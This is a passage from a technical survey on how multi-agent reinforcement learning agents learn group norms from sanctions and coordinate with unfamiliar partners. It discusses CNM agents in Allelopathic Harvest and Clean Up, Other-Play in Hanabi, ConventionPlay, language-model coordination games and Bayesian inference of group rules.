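In the berry-planting game described below, α is 0.2, β is 0.4, and a berry is worth 1 or 2 points. The CNM agent has much less reason to chase anybody than the punishers in the poisonous-berry game do, and because it can't move while firing, even a shot at a nearby target uses up a step. It also loses no points by ignoring an offence.

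Ω does not reward an agent for complying, because the agent's classifier assesses only the other agent in view. A CNM agent learns to comply by being punished, as the agents in the poisonous-berry game did.

### Two games with several workable answers

Allelopathic Harvest is a smaller version of Köster and colleagues' replanting game, with 16 agents instead of 24 and three colours of berry instead of five. Half the agents favour red berries and half favour green, again at 2 points against 1 for any other colour, so blue is nobody's favourite. The field has 384 berry patches, and a patch ripens at a rate proportional to the number of patches of its colour. If r, g and b are the shares of the three colours, the whole field ripens at a rate proportional to

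r² + g² + b².

This comes to 1/3 for an even mixture and 1 for a single colour, so a group that agrees on a colour can have three times as many berries.

An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so grey agents are usually free riders. The chance of turning grey is 1 − m, where m is the share of the most common colour, so it falls as the field becomes more uniform and even willing planters have little left to plant. Vinitsky and colleagues added this feature after agents learned to recolour berries rapidly just to avoid being mistaken for free riders.

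The second game is Clean Up with a start-up problem. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat, and apple growth depends on two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other, and none grow if agents clean both kinds equally. The group therefore has to settle on one kind and get enough members to clean it. Agents take on the colour of the pollution they last cleaned and turn grey if they eat 21 apples in a row without cleaning. The extra rewards are larger than in the first game, with α = 1 and β = 2.

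### What the groups settled on

Vinitsky and colleagues ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and Clean Up 10 times, comparing CNM agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm without the extra reward. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour covered more than half of the field on average in the CNM groups, which also had higher returns. In Clean Up, CNM groups picked one kind of pollution over the other, and their returns rose significantly. The returns include the points agents lost to punishment but exclude Ω, so the increases did not come from collecting the reward for punishing.

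By the formula above, a field that is half one colour ripens only an eighth to a half faster than an even mixture, depending on the mix of the other two colours. But the average share of just over half comes from very different runs. Some groups came close to a single colour and stayed there, others never got far from the even mixture, and one group fell back into complete free-riding late in training.

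Agents with CNM fired about as often as the comparison agents in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up, so their groups did not do better by punishing less. CNM changed whom the agents hit. Vinitsky and colleagues measured how much more likely agents were to be hit when they were grey or wore the second most common colour than when they wore the dominant one. CNM increased this penalty for deviating, which makes it easier for a learning agent to connect the punishment with what it had been planting.

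Vinitsky and colleagues describe the process as a bandwagon. Early in training, agents plant and shoot more or less at random, so by chance they punish some colours more than others. The classifiers learn this difference, and the extra reward then encourages every agent to punish the colours that were already punished more. This widens the difference, and agents begin to avoid planting those colours. The classifiers tend to agree with one another because they all learn from the same public record.

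This process doesn't favour the colour that agents like best. If a group happens to plant a lot of blue early on while punishing free riders, the classifiers learn to treat blue planters as acceptable, and the group can settle on blue. Several groups ended up with mostly blue fields, although red or green would have left half the agents better off and none worse off.

Agreeing on blue is still better for the agents than having no agreement. A blue field ripens three times as fast as an even mixture. Each blue berry is worth 1 point, while berries picked at random from the mixture are worth 4/3 on average, so agents in a blue group can collect up to 2.25 times as many points. With the same number of berries, a red norm would give them 50% more points than a blue one, because half of the agents would get 2 points per berry. Later in training, the mostly blue fields drifted slightly away from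 blue. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest this may be because no agent prefers blue.

The blue groups are some evidence that the agents learn their norm from each other and not from a hint in the game's rewards. The designers still have some influence over the norm's content, though, because they decide which acts leave a visible trace. An agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, so those are the acts a group can learn to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier needs such a visual cue, and suggest that a classifier trained on short video clips might support other norms.

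### Freezing, privacy and the size of the reward

In all the results so far, the classifier stopped learning partway through training, while the agents' policies continued to learn. It stopped after 50 million steps in Clean Up. For Allelopathic Harvest, the main text gives 50 million and the appendix 100 million. To test whether this and other features mattered, Vinitsky and colleagues changed them one at a time, with ten runs for each change. They used only Clean Up, which runs faster because it has fewer agents.

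When the classifier never stopped learning, the group's return rose sharply early on, then quickly fell. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why, but they offer two explanations. The first is that agents soon stop free-riding while some random shooting continues. If most of the remaining targets are cooperative, the classifier may learn that cooperative agents get punished. The second is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier because its new data no longer contain examples of it, as could happen here once nobody free-rides.

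The equal weighting of punishments and non-punishments probably makes the first problem worse. If every agent in the record looks the same, agents punish that behaviour at the average rate, so the best prediction is 0.5, which is also the threshold at which shooting earns a reward. In a perfectly obedient group, the predictions of a classifier that continues to learn would stay near this threshold, and a few random shots could push them above it.

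Freezing avoids this, but it depends on good timing. Vinitsky and colleagues chose when to freeze by running the game without a freeze and noting when the classifier's accuracy passed 0.9 (averaged over punishments and non-punishments, so that always predicting "no punishment" would score only 0.5). Accuracy stayed fairly high after the freeze, so the norm did not move far from the frozen version. Little would have pushed it to change, since the same agents stayed together throughout.

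When sanctions were private, so that each classifier learned only from punishments its own agent had observed, groups earned more than the comparison agents but less than groups with a public record. Each agent had far fewer examples to learn from, and the examples differed between agents.

In *Gossip Agents*, a newer experiment on reputation, Wu and Silva (2026) also found that the spread of information affects how much agents cooperate. They trained agents in a game called Harvest, where apples stop growing back in any area that the agents strip bare. Each agent forms an opinion of the others it sees, and its own reward depends partly on its reputation. Wu and Silva varied whether opinions spread to no one, to nearby agents or to the whole population. In Harvest, sharing reputations raised rewards from the game and made behaviour more peaceful. These agents learn who has misbehaved, but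 unlike CNM agents they don't have to learn which acts count as misbehaviour, because Wu and Silva fixed that in advance.

In the last variation, Vinitsky and colleagues set both α and β to 0.9. Returns fell slightly but stayed above those of the comparison agents. An apple is worth 1 point, so with a penalty of 0.9 an agent can gain by shooting an innocent rival if this secures one more apple. With the usual penalty of 2, the agent would have to secure more than two extra apples to gain.

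### Moving from a red group to a green one

Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that databases of sanctions could help agents adapt to local customs, but they did not test this. Each agent in their experiments stayed in the population it trained with. Melting Pot has Allelopathic Harvest scenarios with unfamiliar co-players, but they did not report results from these scenarios. The following is a prediction based on how the model works.

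An agent whose classifier was frozen in a group that settled on red could be placed in a group that settled on green.

| Agent in view | Newcomer's extra reward for firing | Under the local norm |
|---|---|---|
| Red (planted red) | −0.4 | Forbidden |
| Green (planted green) | +0.2 | Permitted |
| Blue (planted blue) | +0.2 | Forbidden |
| Grey (probably free-riding) | +0.2 | Forbidden |

The newcomer's classifier correctly judges blue planters and free riders, whom both groups punish. It would get half right in a test with one example of each colour. But in an established green group, nearly every agent in view is green, so nearly every shot that earns the newcomer a reward hits a resident who has done nothing wrong. The newcomer is the only agent that regularly plants red, and its classifier never assesses its own behaviour.

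The residents' classifiers assess the newcomer. Each resident earns a reward of 0.2 for hitting the newcomer when it is red. A second hit within 50 steps makes the newcomer lose as much reward as it would get from ten ordinary berries. The newcomer's planting also hurts the residents. If it turned 20 of the 384 patches red in an otherwise green field, and nobody changed them back, the whole field would ripen about 10% more slowly.

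If the newcomer's policy is also frozen, as in a zero-shot test, it will probably keep following its old norm, breaking the local one and punishing the wrong agents for as long as it stays. Its return is likely to be poor, though a newcomer that prefers green berries might do better than one that prefers red, because the berries there are green.

A newcomer whose policy continues to learn could end up complying with the local norm while enforcing its old one against the residents. The residents shoot it when it is red or grey but not when it is green, so it should gradually learn to plant green. But its frozen classifier still predicts that green planters will be punished, and it still receives 0.2 from Ω for shooting them. A successful shot also removes a competitor for berries. The residents are unlikely to correct this, because their classifiers respond to an agent's colour and not to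 which agents it shoots.

### Learning from local sanctions

Suppose the newcomer's classifier resumes learning when the newcomer joins the group. An obedient group commits few offences to learn from, but the newcomer adds some by planting red. Whether it learns what the group punishes may depend on whose punishments it can see, because its own mistaken punishments also go into the record.

In an invented example, the red newcomer has 100 chances to shoot green residents and shoots 20 times. The residents have 100 chances to shoot the newcomer and shoot 10 times. They also have 1,000 chances to shoot one another and take none.

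| Record | Rate for green targets | Rate for red targets | Average rate | What the classifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20 of 1,100 (1.8%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 2.5% | Red forbidden, green permitted |
| Private | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 15% | Green forbidden, red permitted |

With the public record, the newcomer learns the local norm. Two thirds of the recorded punishments were its own mistakes, but the many times residents left each other alone outweigh them. The private record here contains only the newcomer's own encounters, and it leads to the opposite conclusion. The newcomer shoots green agents because its classifier expects them to be punished, then treats its own shots as evidence that it was right. A designer could avoid this error by leaving an agent's own shots out of its record, or by letting it watch how residents treat each other.

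Once the classifier has learned the local norm, enforcement might improve immediately, because the policy receives the classifier's predictions as an input. This would work only if the policy had learned to follow those predictions. In the red group after the freeze, the classifier predicted punishment exactly when an agent was green, blue or grey. Because the policy also receives the image, it may have learned to fire at green agents directly instead of relying on the prediction.

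Compliance would take longer in any case. The classifier makes predictions about other agents, so it doesn't directly train the newcomer to stop planting red. The newcomer has to learn that by being punished and slowly revising its policy. Enforcement would again carry over more easily than compliance, and this time that would include knowing whom to punish.

Continuing to train the classifier made returns collapse in Clean Up. An agent that freezes its classifier cannot learn a new group's norm, but one that never freezes it may lose its original group's norm even while still in that group. Freezing the classifier in a stable group and resuming training when its predictions begin to fail might help, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not test this.

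### Later agents, and whether they met strangers

Several researchers have since built agents that learn from sanctions or other signs of what a group punishes. Because a single hit is ambiguous, one approach is to give agents more information. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024), agents learn norms from sanctions, from hints, and from messages that state which behaviour could lead to which sanction.

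In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), agents learn to detect defection using the game's rewards, and they adjust how often and how hard they punish according to how serious the defection is. They therefore lose less reward to punishment that achieves nothing. But an agent that recognises offences by their effect on rewards has no obvious way to learn a silly rule.

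In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues (2024) trained 16 agents in a version of Allelopathic Harvest with an "altar" in the middle of the map that shows the approved colour. An agent that steps on the altar stores that colour in a memory slot. As in the poisonous-berry game, the environment rewards correct punishment. A punisher gains 10 points for hitting an agent of any colour but the approved one and loses 10 for hitting an agent of the approved colour. The target loses 10 either way.

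Groups with the altar earned more throughout training than groups with the same rewards but no altar. Both kinds of group ended up with more than 95% of the field in one colour, but more agents kept free-riding or planting other colours in the groups without the altar. Agents with the altar made more correct punishments as training went on, while agents without it largely stopped punishing once the field was uniform.

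An altar could let newcomers read the local rule on arrival. Trivedi and colleagues predict that agents that learn to read altars will adapt quickly in new environments, but they did not test this. Their altar showed red in every run, so an agent could learn from its rewards to punish everything except red without learning that the colour on the altar is the one to protect. There is little reason to expect such an agent to understand a green altar. Training with altars of different colours would prepare agents better, and Trivedi and colleagues suggest varying the altar's content in future work.

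*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) tests a language-model agent in an unfamiliar group. Sarkar and colleagues point out that real sanctions may be private and therefore too sparse to train a classifier like CNM's. Their agent, which runs on GPT-4, tries to work out whose rules the group follows. It arrives in a farming village called Skymeadow with instructions to "be a good citizen". One or more chieftains announce which fruit to harvest, and scripted residents criticise anyone who harvests the wrong one.

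For each action it considers, the newcomer predicts whether the community would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. It adjusts the weight it gives each chieftain according to how well that chieftain's judgements match the community's. For example, if each mismatch halved a chieftain's weight, one who had been wrong three times would count for an eighth as much as one who had always been right. The newcomer can then use the most trusted chieftain's judgement to decide whether to pick a new fruit that nobody has yet been criticised for picking.

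In the first experiment, the residents ignored the only chieftain. The newcomer still often picked the chieftain's apples when there was one resident to criticise it, but almost never did when there were five. A version without the weights and predictions kept picking many apples despite the residents' criticism. In the second experiment, the residents obeyed one of several chieftains. The full version of the newcomer picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the simpler version often failed. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting three times.

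The newcomer does well in this test with an unfamiliar group, but the test is easier than the move from red to green. The newcomer has not lived under a different chieftain before, so it has no old norm to give up. The residents also criticize in plain words, which can name the chieftain or the fruit and so convey much more than a hit from a beam.

The refusals to answer in Wynn and colleagues' debates are just as uninformative. Newcomers there had to learn one of 48 arbitrary rules, such as replacing "because" with an invented word. A newcomer that only remembered its last ten debates mostly failed, even when it ran on a frontier model. Wynn and colleagues then added separate components for learning norms. The one closest to CNM compares messages that followed the rule with the newcomer's own messages that the group had refused to answer. These components helped considerably, but results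 varied a lot with the kind of rule and the model. Newcomers that attended to refusals also copied other members' irrelevant habits less, though they did not stop entirely.

Neither the CNM agents nor the altar agents faced a group with a different norm. The language-model newcomers in Skymeadow did join a new group, but they brought no old norm with them. In 2026, Leibo and colleagues, some of whom built CNM, still present the claim that newcomers adopt norms by observing sanctions as a conjecture.

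A newcomer that relies on sanctions has fewer punishments to observe when its group obeys the norm well, so it may have to commit offences itself to find out what they are. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, avoid this problem by having newcomers infer the rules from experienced agents' behaviour, without sanctions.

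## Why conventions learned among familiar partners fail with strangers

A newcomer that moves from a red-planting group to a green-planting one plants the wrong colour, and the residents shoot it for that. Most research on unfamiliar partners studies mismatched conventions in games without punishment. These are usually fully cooperative games, in which all players receive the same reward, so a mismatch hurts everyone and nobody has a motive to cause one.

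### Good scores at home, bad scores elsewhere

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise.

Two agents that train together soon agree on a lever. Suppose they start by pulling levers at random and happen to both pull lever 4 slightly more often than any other. Each then gets more reward from lever 4 and pulls it more, which makes it more rewarding for the other. Eventually they always pull lever 4 and score 1. Another pair may settle on lever 7. Training maximises J(π¹, π²), the expected return of the two policies together, and all ten conventions give the same maximum.

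Self-play means playing with the partners an agent trained with, and cross-play means playing with partners from a separate training run. Suppose a game has four equally good conventions, and four training runs have each settled on a different one.

| | Partner from run A | Partner from run B | Partner from run C | Partner from run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent from run A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent from run B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
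| Agent from run C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent from run D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal are all 1. The average of the whole table is 4/16, or 1/4. With k conventions, the average is k/k², or 1/k. Two fresh training runs also have an expected cross-play score of 1/k if each is equally likely to reach any convention, because the second run has one chance in k of matching the first.

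Some conventions are easier to find than others. If training reaches convention i with probability pᵢ, the expected cross-play score is Σ pᵢ², which is higher than the 1/k expected when all k conventions are equally likely. With two conventions and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.82, but an agent with the common convention still scores 0 whenever it meets a partner with the rare one.

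*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) shows that separately trained groups can learn incompatible conventions. In one game, ten agents drive around a grid to reach goals and lose points when they collide. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. In another game, a speaker uses 20 meaningless symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. This allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different languages, so separately trained pairs almost never share one.

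### Training with relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues then change one lever so that it is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. Agents in self-play have no reason to choose it, since every other lever is worth more. For strangers it is the best choice, because it is the only lever worth 0.9 and both can identify it. The nine remaining levers look alike, so two strangers who choose among them match one time in nine and expect about 0.11 points.

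Other-Play is a training method that leads agents to such choices. It uses the game's symmetries, which are relabellings of states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the nine equal levers is one. If Φ is the set of all symmetries, Other-Play looks for

π* = argmax_π E_{φ∼Φ} J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after relabelling. The policy "pull lever 4" turns into "pull lever 7" under one relabelling and "pull lever 2" under another, so its expected score falls to 1/9. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever. In practice, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every training episode.

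Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited number of hints to point out colours or ranks, and score up to 25 points by playing the cards of each colour in order. Experienced partners attach extra meanings to hints, such as "play your newest card". The five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 5! = 120 ways, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains.

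The 2020 results compare four versions of SAD, which was then a leading self-play method for Hanabi. The auxiliary task trains an agent to predict whether its cards are safe to play or discard. Each version had 12 agents, which differed in random seed and network design.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
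| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, so they don't show which agents will fail with a stranger. Other-Play helped a lot, but the auxiliary task alone helped more. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The test was small, but the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

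Other-Play only removes conventions that stop working when the labels are swapped. One Hanabi agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled. The designer must also know the symmetries, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding them is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) gives a way to learn them instead.

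Even with the right symmetries, several policies can tie for the best Other-Play score but still be incompatible with one another. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that adding a tie-breaking rule fixes this. They found the fix unsatisfying because the field had set out to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking. Some of the failure may also come from ordinary training settings. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that standard methods do far better in cross-play when they keep agents' choices much more random during training.

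Another difficulty is that many potential partners already rely on conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measured how much less often Hanabi players' cards fail than the literal content of the hints would predict. The gap was 1.6 percentage points for agents that had learned to read hints only literally and 26.2 for human players from an online community that teaches its conventions. It was 27.6 in a second collection of human games, from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025). An agent that avoids conventions would miss much of what such players mean.

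### Language models that each find their own choice natural

Language models can pick incompatible conventions without joint training, just from reading a description of the game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees an animal and Bob guesses which it is, for a shared reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without penalty, or take a penalty of 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

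If Bob reads the light correctly with probability p, signalling has an expected value of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. This is more than the certain 5 from removing the wall only if p is above 3/4. Because "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, strangers should expect p to be about 1/2, which gives signalling an expected value of about zero.

Frontier models signalled anyway, but they didn't always agree on what a signal meant. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean a dog, and each justified its choice as the natural one. Newer models are not reliably better. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Wording also matters, because agents that write their strategy as code often match animals to signals in alphabetical order,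 and that order reverses in German, where "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

Hayler and colleagues' remedy is a short text that all developers agree to put in their agents' prompts. It tells an agent, for example, to avoid a signal if another would have worked just as well. This is roughly Other-Play's principle in words, and with it the models in Cat & Dog consistently removed the wall. However, the text can make agents too cautious. In games where agents could have built up a convention with their partners as they played, they kept choosing the safe option. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) instead give agents something to agree on by training them to attend to the same conspicuous objects.

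### Steering training with a few observations

A group that already drives on the left will not change sides because a newcomer has reasoned well about symmetry. The newcomer has to find out which convention the group uses. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, observationally augmented self-play, the designer records a small sample of the group's actions and then trains a simulated group that gets extra credit for agreeing with the sample. Each agent i in the simulation maximises

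J_i(π_i, π_₋ᵢ) + λ Σ_{(s,a)∈D_i} log π_i(a | s).

The first term is the agent's usual return when it plays with the others. D_i contains the recorded situations s and actions a for agent i's role, and the second term rises as the agent becomes more likely to act as the resident did. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments.

A newcomer can learn a group's convention from a small sample of its behavior, because it only needs to identify which of a few stable conventions the group follows. Self-play teaches the rest of the skill. In a driving game with ten agents, self-play plus 20 observations, two per agent, was enough to get newcomers onto the correct side of the road. Agents that only imitated the same 20 observations did not learn to drive well.

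Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove that observations help under certain conditions. Their theorem concerns a simplified kind of training in which two players take turns switching to their best response. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which this process ends at that convention. The game must have a property they call Markov strategic complements, which means that if one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other's best response does not move further from it.

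For example, suppose two drivers share five roads, and each does best to keep everywhere to the side that the other uses on most roads. If the first driver starts on the left on two roads and on the right on three, both end up on the right. If the first driver's starting policy is corrected after one observation of the group keeping left on a third road, it has three lefts and two rights, and both drivers end up on the left. When the property holds and the process always converges, every starting policy that would have led to the group's convention still does so after such a correction, and some observations make other starting policies lead there too.

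In the theorem, the observations affect only the starting point of learning. Forcing agents to obey them throughout training could create new stable outcomes. Suppose five agents each score a point for every other agent that makes the same choice, and one of them must always choose A. The other four can then settle on B, which is stable only because the fifth cannot switch. In theory, the weight λ should therefore decrease during training, although a fixed weight worked in the experiments.

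The method can also find conventions that self-play misses. In a version of the Stag Hunt, two agents can gather plants for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Hunting yields fewer points than gathering while the partner is still bad at it, and no pair learned to hunt in ordinary training. Newcomers given a moderate number of observations of a hunter often learned to hunt, and they scored higher than pairs that had trained together without observations.

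The designer needs an accurate simulator and must retrain for every new group. The group's behaviour must also be an equilibrium, meaning that no member could do better by changing its own policy alone. Without that assumption, a few observations would fit far too many possible groups.

### Training with many kinds of partner

If designers can't observe the group beforehand, they can train one agent with a varied population of partners and hope that it learns to recognise what each is doing. Fictitious Co-Play, a common method, runs self-play several times and saves agents from different stages of training, including half-trained ones, to use as partners. A new agent learns to maximise its average return across all of them. Its network has a memory, so the agent can use its partner's first moves to choose its own later ones.

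Copying a partner's choice is very effective in repeated play. With eight levers and 20 rounds, an agent can guess in the first round and copy its partner's lever from then on. Its expected score is (1/8 + 19)/20 of the maximum, or about 95.6%, compared with 12.5% for a single round. But the agent must have learned in training that copying works.

Training populations are often less varied than they look. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that agents from two population methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, depended on the procedure that generated their training partners, even though every test partner was new. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, add variety by blocking some of the game's states, which exposes agents to many kinds of suboptimal partner. *Theory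 of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) has the agent infer its partner's intent and adapt its strategy to match.

Varying the tasks instead of the partners has produced mixed results. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), an agent trained on many tasks without a partner population came within about 2.5% of an ideal agent's cross-play score in a simple game. But in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), agents trained this way still did worse with new partners in a foraging game. The method that did well with both new places and new partners varied the tasks as well as the partners.

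Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, point out another gap. If every training partner sticks to one convention, the agent learns always to give way, even to a partner that could have switched to something better. ConventionPlay therefore includes partners that can adapt, but only to some conventions:

1. Train 30 or 40 agents in self-play and play every pair together. Agents that score alike with the same partners count as having the same convention.
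2. Give each intermediate partner a random set of at least two conventions, but not all of them. Train it to respond as well as it can to agents that follow those conventions.
3. Train the final agent with the stubborn agents from the first step and the limited ones from the second.

The final agent can't tell at first which kind of partner it has. It learns to try a more valuable convention for a while and to give way if the partner doesn't follow.

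Sriraman and colleagues used three tasks. The first is a matching game with eight actions and 20 rounds. In the second, two agents must meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, two agents build an object by one of five routes and must prepare the right tools in time. The scores below are percentages of each game's reward range, for versions in which every convention has a different value. No agent could reach 100, because many partners could follow only poor conventions. ConventionPlay's scores are for the version that groups conventions by spectral clustering, a standard clustering method.

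| Task | Fixed partners: best rival | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best rival | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

ConventionPlay's gains come mainly with adaptive partners, especially in Task-Relay, where rival agents and their partners often waited for each other. When a fixed partner in the matching game used the worst convention, ConventionPlay agents spent three to six rounds trying alternatives, while most rival agents adopted the partner's convention within one to three rounds.

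ConventionPlay brought no gain when all conventions were equally good and partners were fixed, as in the table of zeros and ones, because steering a partner from one convention to an equally good one doesn't raise the score. ConventionPlay scored 94.4 in the matching game, against 95.6 for the best rival, and fell further behind in the other two tasks. The method also relies on a training population that covers the conventions the agent will meet. The tests met this condition fairly well, since they used the same eight actions, six landmarks and five routes as training.

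### When a mismatch draws punishment

Most of this research assumes that the players want the same thing. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) explicitly states that ad hoc teamwork, the study of agents that join unfamiliar teammates, assumes that teammates' goals never conflict. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave settings where players' interests partly conflict to future work.

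Punishment changes the value of guessing. In the lever game a wrong guess costs nothing, so any guess is better than refusing to play. Now suppose that a mismatch also brings a penalty c. With k equally likely conventions, a guess is worth

1/k − c(k − 1)/k,

which is negative once c exceeds 1/(k − 1). With ten conventions, a penalty of just over a ninth of the reward makes it better to do nothing. A stranger that cannot learn the local norm then has a reason to behave like Dev, the driver who stops short of every junction.

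Each of the three remedies would also have its own problems, though nobody has tested them against groups that punish. In Allelopathic Harvest, red and green are symmetric, so blue, the colour nobody prefers, corresponds to the 0.9 lever. If strangers divided evenly between red and green, the field would ripen at half speed and its berries would be worth 1.5 points on average, giving a relative yield of 0.75, compared with 1 for an all-blue field. Agents that followed Other-Play's reasoning would therefore probably plant blue, which is sensible if everybody does it but breaks the norm in a group that already enforces green.

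Observations of an obedient group show what its members avoid but contain few punishments, so a newcomer trained on them might learn to comply without learning to enforce. The theorem's condition can also fail when free-riding is possible. If nobody else cleans up pollution, an agent may do best to clean some itself. If its partner starts cleaning but doesn't yet punish idlers, the agent does better to stop cleaning and eat instead. The partner's move toward the norm thus shifts the agent's best response away from it.

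An agent that tried alternatives, as in ConventionPlay, would lose many points in the poisonous-berry game. The penalty is 35 points, so if residents punished half of all offences, an agent that tried three to six forbidden berries would lose an average of 52.5 to 105 points. A resident in the earlier example earned only 88 in total. However, an agent that had trained with many groups that punish different things might learn to stop after the first penalty.

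Coordinating with strangers is harder when interests conflict, because agents may disagree about which norm is better. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives them payoffs of 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. The first has the higher total and the second is more equal, so two designers who both want to be fair could train their agents to insist on different options.

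In a more complex game, two agents can collect some coins only together, which gives the higher total reward but benefits one agent more. Stastny and colleagues trained agents to follow one of two norms and to punish departures from it. One norm requires the agents to always collect these coins together, while the other sometimes lets the disadvantaged agent take a coin for itself. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result under either norm, pairs with the same norm scored 0.82 and 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which norm. This is probably because a partner with the stricter norm punishes an agent for taking a coin it considers its due, but a partner with the lenient norm has no reason to punish an agent that never takes one.

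Agents can do well in self-play and still fail with strangers. Suppose each agent follows its own norm until its partner departs from it once, and from then on does whatever hurts the partner most. Two agents with the same norm never trigger the punishment and score perfectly. Stastny and colleagues prove for a class of repeated games that when two such agents have different norms, each eventually gets no more than it could secure against an opponent trying only to harm it.

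The proposed remedy is an agent that accepts both norms. Before it punishes a partner, it checks whether that partner is following the other norm, and if so, it picks a norm again at random. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, this raised the score to 0.91 when one agent was flexible and to 0.69 when the other was. But a flexible agent always ends up following the norm of a partner that never changes its own. That suits a newcomer meant to comply with local rules, but it lets an inflexible partner impose the norm that benefits that partner most.

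## Inferring an unfamiliar group's rules from what its members do

The flexible agent that Stastny and colleagues built knew both norms in advance and only had to recognise which one its partner followed. A newcomer to an unfamiliar group usually has many more possible norms to consider. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built newcomers that watch what the residents do and what they pass up, then infer which rules would make that behaviour likely.

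The approach grew out of research on people. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019; Tan is the Zhi-Xuan of the later paper) gives the example of a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees a diner carry a tray to the far end of the room. The diner may like tidying up or may be following a rule. If several more diners do the same, a rule becomes the better explanation, because it would apply to everyone, while tastes differ.

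### A game with candidate rules

A norm-augmented Markov game is an ordinary Markov game plus a set of candidate rules. Each candidate ν is a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 1 if the agent has broken the rule and 0 if it hasn't. Every agent starts with a probability for each candidate, which is its belief that all the agents comply with that rule at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time. An agent also pays a private cost C(ν) for breaking a rule it believes in, so its reward becomes

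R′ = R − Σ_N P(N | h) Σ_{ν∈N} C(ν) ν(h),

where R is the ordinary reward, h is the history so far, and the first sum runs over all possible sets of rules N.

The designers build in the cost C, and no agent punishes another in any of the experiments. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call the results norms, but "rules" is the safer word, since no agent enforces them. They leave out sanctions on the grounds that designers can often simply build in a machine's motivation to comply, so the remaining problem is to find out what the rules are.

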